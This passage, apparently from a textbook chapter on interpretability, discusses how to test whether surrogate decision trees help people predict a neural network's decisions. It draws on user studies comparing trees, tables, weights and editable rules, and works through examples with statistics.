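Suppose the lender wants to know whether its tree helps loan officers predict the network's decisions. The developer picks 20 past applicants with known outcomes, none of whom were used to fit the tree or train the officers, and randomly splits 80 officers into two equal groups. Both groups practise on other applicants and see the network's answers for them. In the test, every officer predicts whether the network will refuse each of the 20 loans, but only one group has the tree.

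The choice of applicants matters because the officers already know about lending. When the network is right, an officer can match it just by judging the applicant correctly. The test therefore needs applicants whom the network judged wrongly, and some on whom the tree and the network disagree. These results are invented:

| Kind of applicant | Number | Officers match network, without tree | Officers match network, with tree |
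|---|---|---|---|
| Network right, tree agrees with it | 12 | 75% | 90% |
| Network wrong, tree agrees with it | 4 | 30% | 80% |
| Tree disagrees with network | 4 | 55% | 15% |
| **All** | **20** | **62%** | **73%** |

The second row is the best evidence that the tree helps, because officers who rely on their own judgement tend to give the right answer there and so fail to match the network. The third row shows that an imperfect surrogate can mislead people, because the officers followed the tree where it mispredicted the network's output.

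The totals depend on the mix of cases. If the three kinds made up 80, 15 and 5 per cent of real applicants, the tree would raise the officers' score from 67 to 85 per cent. A developer who includes extra difficult cases should therefore report each row as well as the total.

Twenty answers from one officer are not independent, so the developer should compute one score per officer before comparing the groups. If the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the 95 per cent interval for the 11-point gain is roughly

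$$11 \pm 1.96 \times 12 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{40} + \frac{1}{40}} \approx 11 \pm 5$$

The score with the tree combines two things: how faithful the tree is, and how often people give the answer that it leads to. Let $\varphi$ be the tree's fidelity on the test cases and $r$ the share of cases in which readers give the tree's answer. With two possible answers, and if readers' slips are unrelated to the tree's errors, the expected match with the network is

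$$r\varphi + (1-r)(1-\varphi)$$

In the example, the tree matched the network in 80 per cent of cases and the officers gave the tree's answer in 87 per cent. The formula gives 72 per cent, close to the 73 per cent in the table. A low score can therefore result from an unfaithful tree or an unreadable one, and the developer needs the first two figures to know which problem to fix.

The developer must also decide whether to leave the explanation on the screen during the test, to see whether readers can use it, or remove it, to see what they have learned. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a test in which participants learned to predict a simulated AI's answers with the help of heatmaps, then made predictions without them. The heatmaps marked the parts of a graph that each answer supposedly depended on. Each participant saw heatmaps at one of four levels of correctness,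 from 100 down to 55 per cent overlap with the parts the answer actually depended on. A deliberately inaccurate explanation is a useful control in any prediction test, because if it raises scores as much as the accurate one, the gain does not come from correct information about the model.

### Noticing the model's mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 participants in total estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model used few or many features, and participants saw either its formula or only its answers. Those who saw a formula with few features were best at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely when they made their own estimates. People who saw the formula were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes than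 people who saw only its answers. The researchers suggest that the extra numbers overloaded those who saw the formula.

These were linear models, so the result may not fully apply to trees, but it shows that an explanation can help people predict a model's output while making them less likely to catch its mistakes. A test of people's decisions should therefore include advice they ought to reject. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), some trees justified a digital assistant's suggestion with an irrelevant feature, such as rush-hour traffic, and participants were supposed to ignore those suggestions.

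A few participants found it easier to memorise all the correct explanations than to learn the rule for spotting incorrect ones. Because a test with too little variety can measure memory instead of understanding, the researchers increased the number of possible verbal explanations from 6 to 47 and made the tree slightly larger.

### Trees, tables and weights

Layout affects how easily people can use the same rules. In 2011, Huysmans and colleagues compared decision tables, trees and written rules, and people performed best with the tables. A table puts all the conditions on one feature in the same column, whereas a tree can test a feature such as debt in several distant places. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022) combines the two by drawing a tree with its features lined up. In a usability study, 24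 volunteers used it with very high accuracy. Yuan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which lining up the features made people much faster but hardly changed their accuracy.

Lage and colleagues (2019) tested how readers' speed changed with the size of a set of rules, the number of newly defined concepts in it and how often terms were repeated. New concepts slowed people most, and repeated terms had the least effect. Suppose the lender defines an applicant as "stretched" if her debt exceeds half her income and she has no savings. The term shortens the rules, but the reader has to work out whether the applicant is stretched before applying them. A developer who shrinks a tree by inventing compound features may therefore make it slower to use.

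Studies comparing decision trees with attribute weights as explanations have given conflicting results. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared them in 27,600 trials with 340 participants. They trained one small network to predict wine quality and another to tell edible from poisonous mushrooms, each from six attributes. They explained each network with a decision tree, a linear formula that weights each attribute, or both. Participants predicted the network's answers and tried to reverse an answer by changing one attribute.

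Weights helped most with the wines, where the attributes had roughly linear effects, and the tree helped most with the mushrooms, where they did not. The mushroom tree was more complex than the wine tree, so its advantage did not come from being small. Two datasets are too few to show that linearity alone made the difference, but the pattern is plausible because trees fit sloping boundaries badly and a linear formula cannot express a rule that depends on combinations of features.

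People who had to recall a decision tree predicted the network's output significantly less accurately than people who could read it. There was no such drop for people who had to recall weights. Earlier interviews with 24 students suggest a reason. One student remembered a threshold as 0.56 when it was 0.72, a mistake that can send a case down the wrong branch. With weights, some students ignored the exact numbers and remembered only which attributes pushed the answer in which direction, and that is often enough to get it right.

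Working out how to change the model's answer was harder than predicting it. An applicant who wants to know how to get her loan approved should therefore be told what to change, rather than given a decision tree to work it out from.

### Explanations that people edit

Chen and colleagues tested whether people understand a tree better if they can rewrite it. They recruited 43 people from a university and asked them to predict an AI's answers about incomes, house prices and heart disease. Fifteen could only read a tree distilled from a network, 14 wrote and edited their own rules, and the other 14 did so with suggestions from a program. The system converted the edited rules into a new network.

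For each of 20 cases per task, participants predicted the AI's answer first without the tree in front of them and then with it. The table shows how often they were right:

| Task | Read only, without → with tree | Edited by hand, without → with tree | Edited with suggestions, without → with tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6% → 77.1% | 80.6% → 87.5% | 81.4% → 91.9% |
| House prices | 61.6% → 61.9% | 82.5% → 89.6% | 80.6% → 87.6% |
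| Heart disease | 60.5% → 74.4% | 89.2% → 92.8% | 84.4% → 93.9% |

Both editing groups also rated their own understanding of the AI's decisions higher than people who only read the tree did. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating was 0.31 among those who only read the tree, 1.69 among those who edited it by hand and 1.36 among those who edited it with suggestions.

The groups were predicting different models, so the results may overstate how effective editing is. People who edited predicted a network built from their own rules, which they knew before the test. All participants had seen a guideline rule for each task, but Chen and colleagues had deliberately trained the read-only network on data that followed a different pattern, so the readers had to predict a model that conflicted with what they had just learned.

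On data like the original network's training data, accuracy was 78.9 per cent for the read-only network, 69.9 per cent after editing with suggestions and 59.8 per cent after editing by hand. On data that fitted the guideline, the edited models were far more accurate than the original. The experiment supports editing as a way to build a model that its users can predict. Testing whether editing helps people understand an existing network would require all the groups to predict that same network.

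The results of the group that only read the tree are more relevant to distillation. The study's house-price trees matched their networks in 96.8 per cent of cases on average, so anyone who followed the tree should have been right nearly every time. Readers were right only 61.9 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. If their trees were as faithful as the average, the formula above implies that readers gave the tree's answer in only about 63 per cent of cases. Some may have understood the tree but not believed it, since one reader complained that having more bedrooms led to a low price when it should logically have been high.

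### Units and features whose meaning is unknown

The reader could make that complaint only because she knew what a bedroom is. If the tree had tested "feature 17 above 0.42", she could have followed the path just as well but would have had no reason to object. Prediction tests can miss this difference between following a rule and being able to judge it. In their interviews, Rawshan and colleagues replaced "poisonous" and "edible" with "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that students would rely on the explanation rather than on what they already knew. A student could therefore predict the network's output correctly without knowing which mushrooms it had classified as poisonous. Replacing the labels is a sensible way to measure how well people can use an explanation, but it cannot show whether they could judge the model's rule.

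A tree with meaningless features still lets someone reproduce an answer by hand or check that two cases follow the same path, but it doesn't help an applicant see what to change or a doctor recognise a mistake. The developer can often make the tree more useful by choosing features that people understand better. *Improving Explanations* (2026) uses a scale of how understandable features are when selecting a model's inputs. Its explanations also show each numerical value next to the average, which helps a reader who knows the feature but not what counts as high.

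A list of influential units, such as "unit 2,113 added 3.0 and unit 87 subtracted 1.0", is even less useful to an outside reader, because it contains no rule for predicting the output for the next applicant. She could still get a perfect score on a prediction test that shows the contributions of all the last-layer units for each applicant, because she would only have to add them up and check the sign. The test should show her the applicant's details and hide the contributions, as Rawshan and colleagues did with attribute contributions during testing.

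A developer who can intervene on the network can use even unnamed units, so her understanding needs a different test. For example, researchers could ask her to predict whether a decision will change when they set unit 2,113 to zero. To find out whether a unit's description adds anything, they could give one group of developers the description and another group only the number, then ask both to predict which new applicants will activate the unit. The success of weights in Rawshan and colleagues' study can't replace this test, because those weights applied to familiar attributes such as alcohol.

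### How large a readable tree can be

Chen and colleagues limited their trees to a depth of 4 and 16 leaves to keep them manageable, but did not compare other sizes. The poor results on house prices show that a tree within this limit can still fail. The mushroom study shows that the more complex of two trees can be the more helpful one, though it was for a different dataset. Lage and colleagues varied the size of rule sets and found that larger ones took longer to use. This supports a preference for smaller explanations but does not establish a particular maximum.

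Faithful trees can be far larger than any of these. Di Castro and Bertini (2019), in *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization*, used decision trees to imitate a neural network on credit data. A tree with 101 nodes (51 leaves) reached 94.2 per cent fidelity, and one with 325 nodes (163 leaves) reached 100 per cent. Five people with extensive machine learning experience tried the interactive display, which lets users collapse branches. All five correctly answered questions about a simple flower dataset, then explored the credit data freely. Two of them spent almost an hour on the credit data. This shows that motivated experts will study a large tree, but nobody tested whether they could predict the network's outputs afterwards.

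Any limit on tree size also depends on the task. A tree may be easy to follow along one path on the screen but far too large to remember whole, so a single limit such as "at most 16 leaves" cannot suit both tasks.

A developer can instead choose the tree's size with a prediction test on the intended readers. Suppose a tree with 16 leaves has a fidelity of 95 per cent, and readers give its answer in 80 per cent of cases. A tree with 4 leaves has a fidelity of 88 per cent, but readers give its answer in 95 per cent of cases. By the formula above, readers match the network 77 per cent of the time with the larger tree and 84 per cent with the smaller one. The larger tree would be better if a program applied it rather than a reader.
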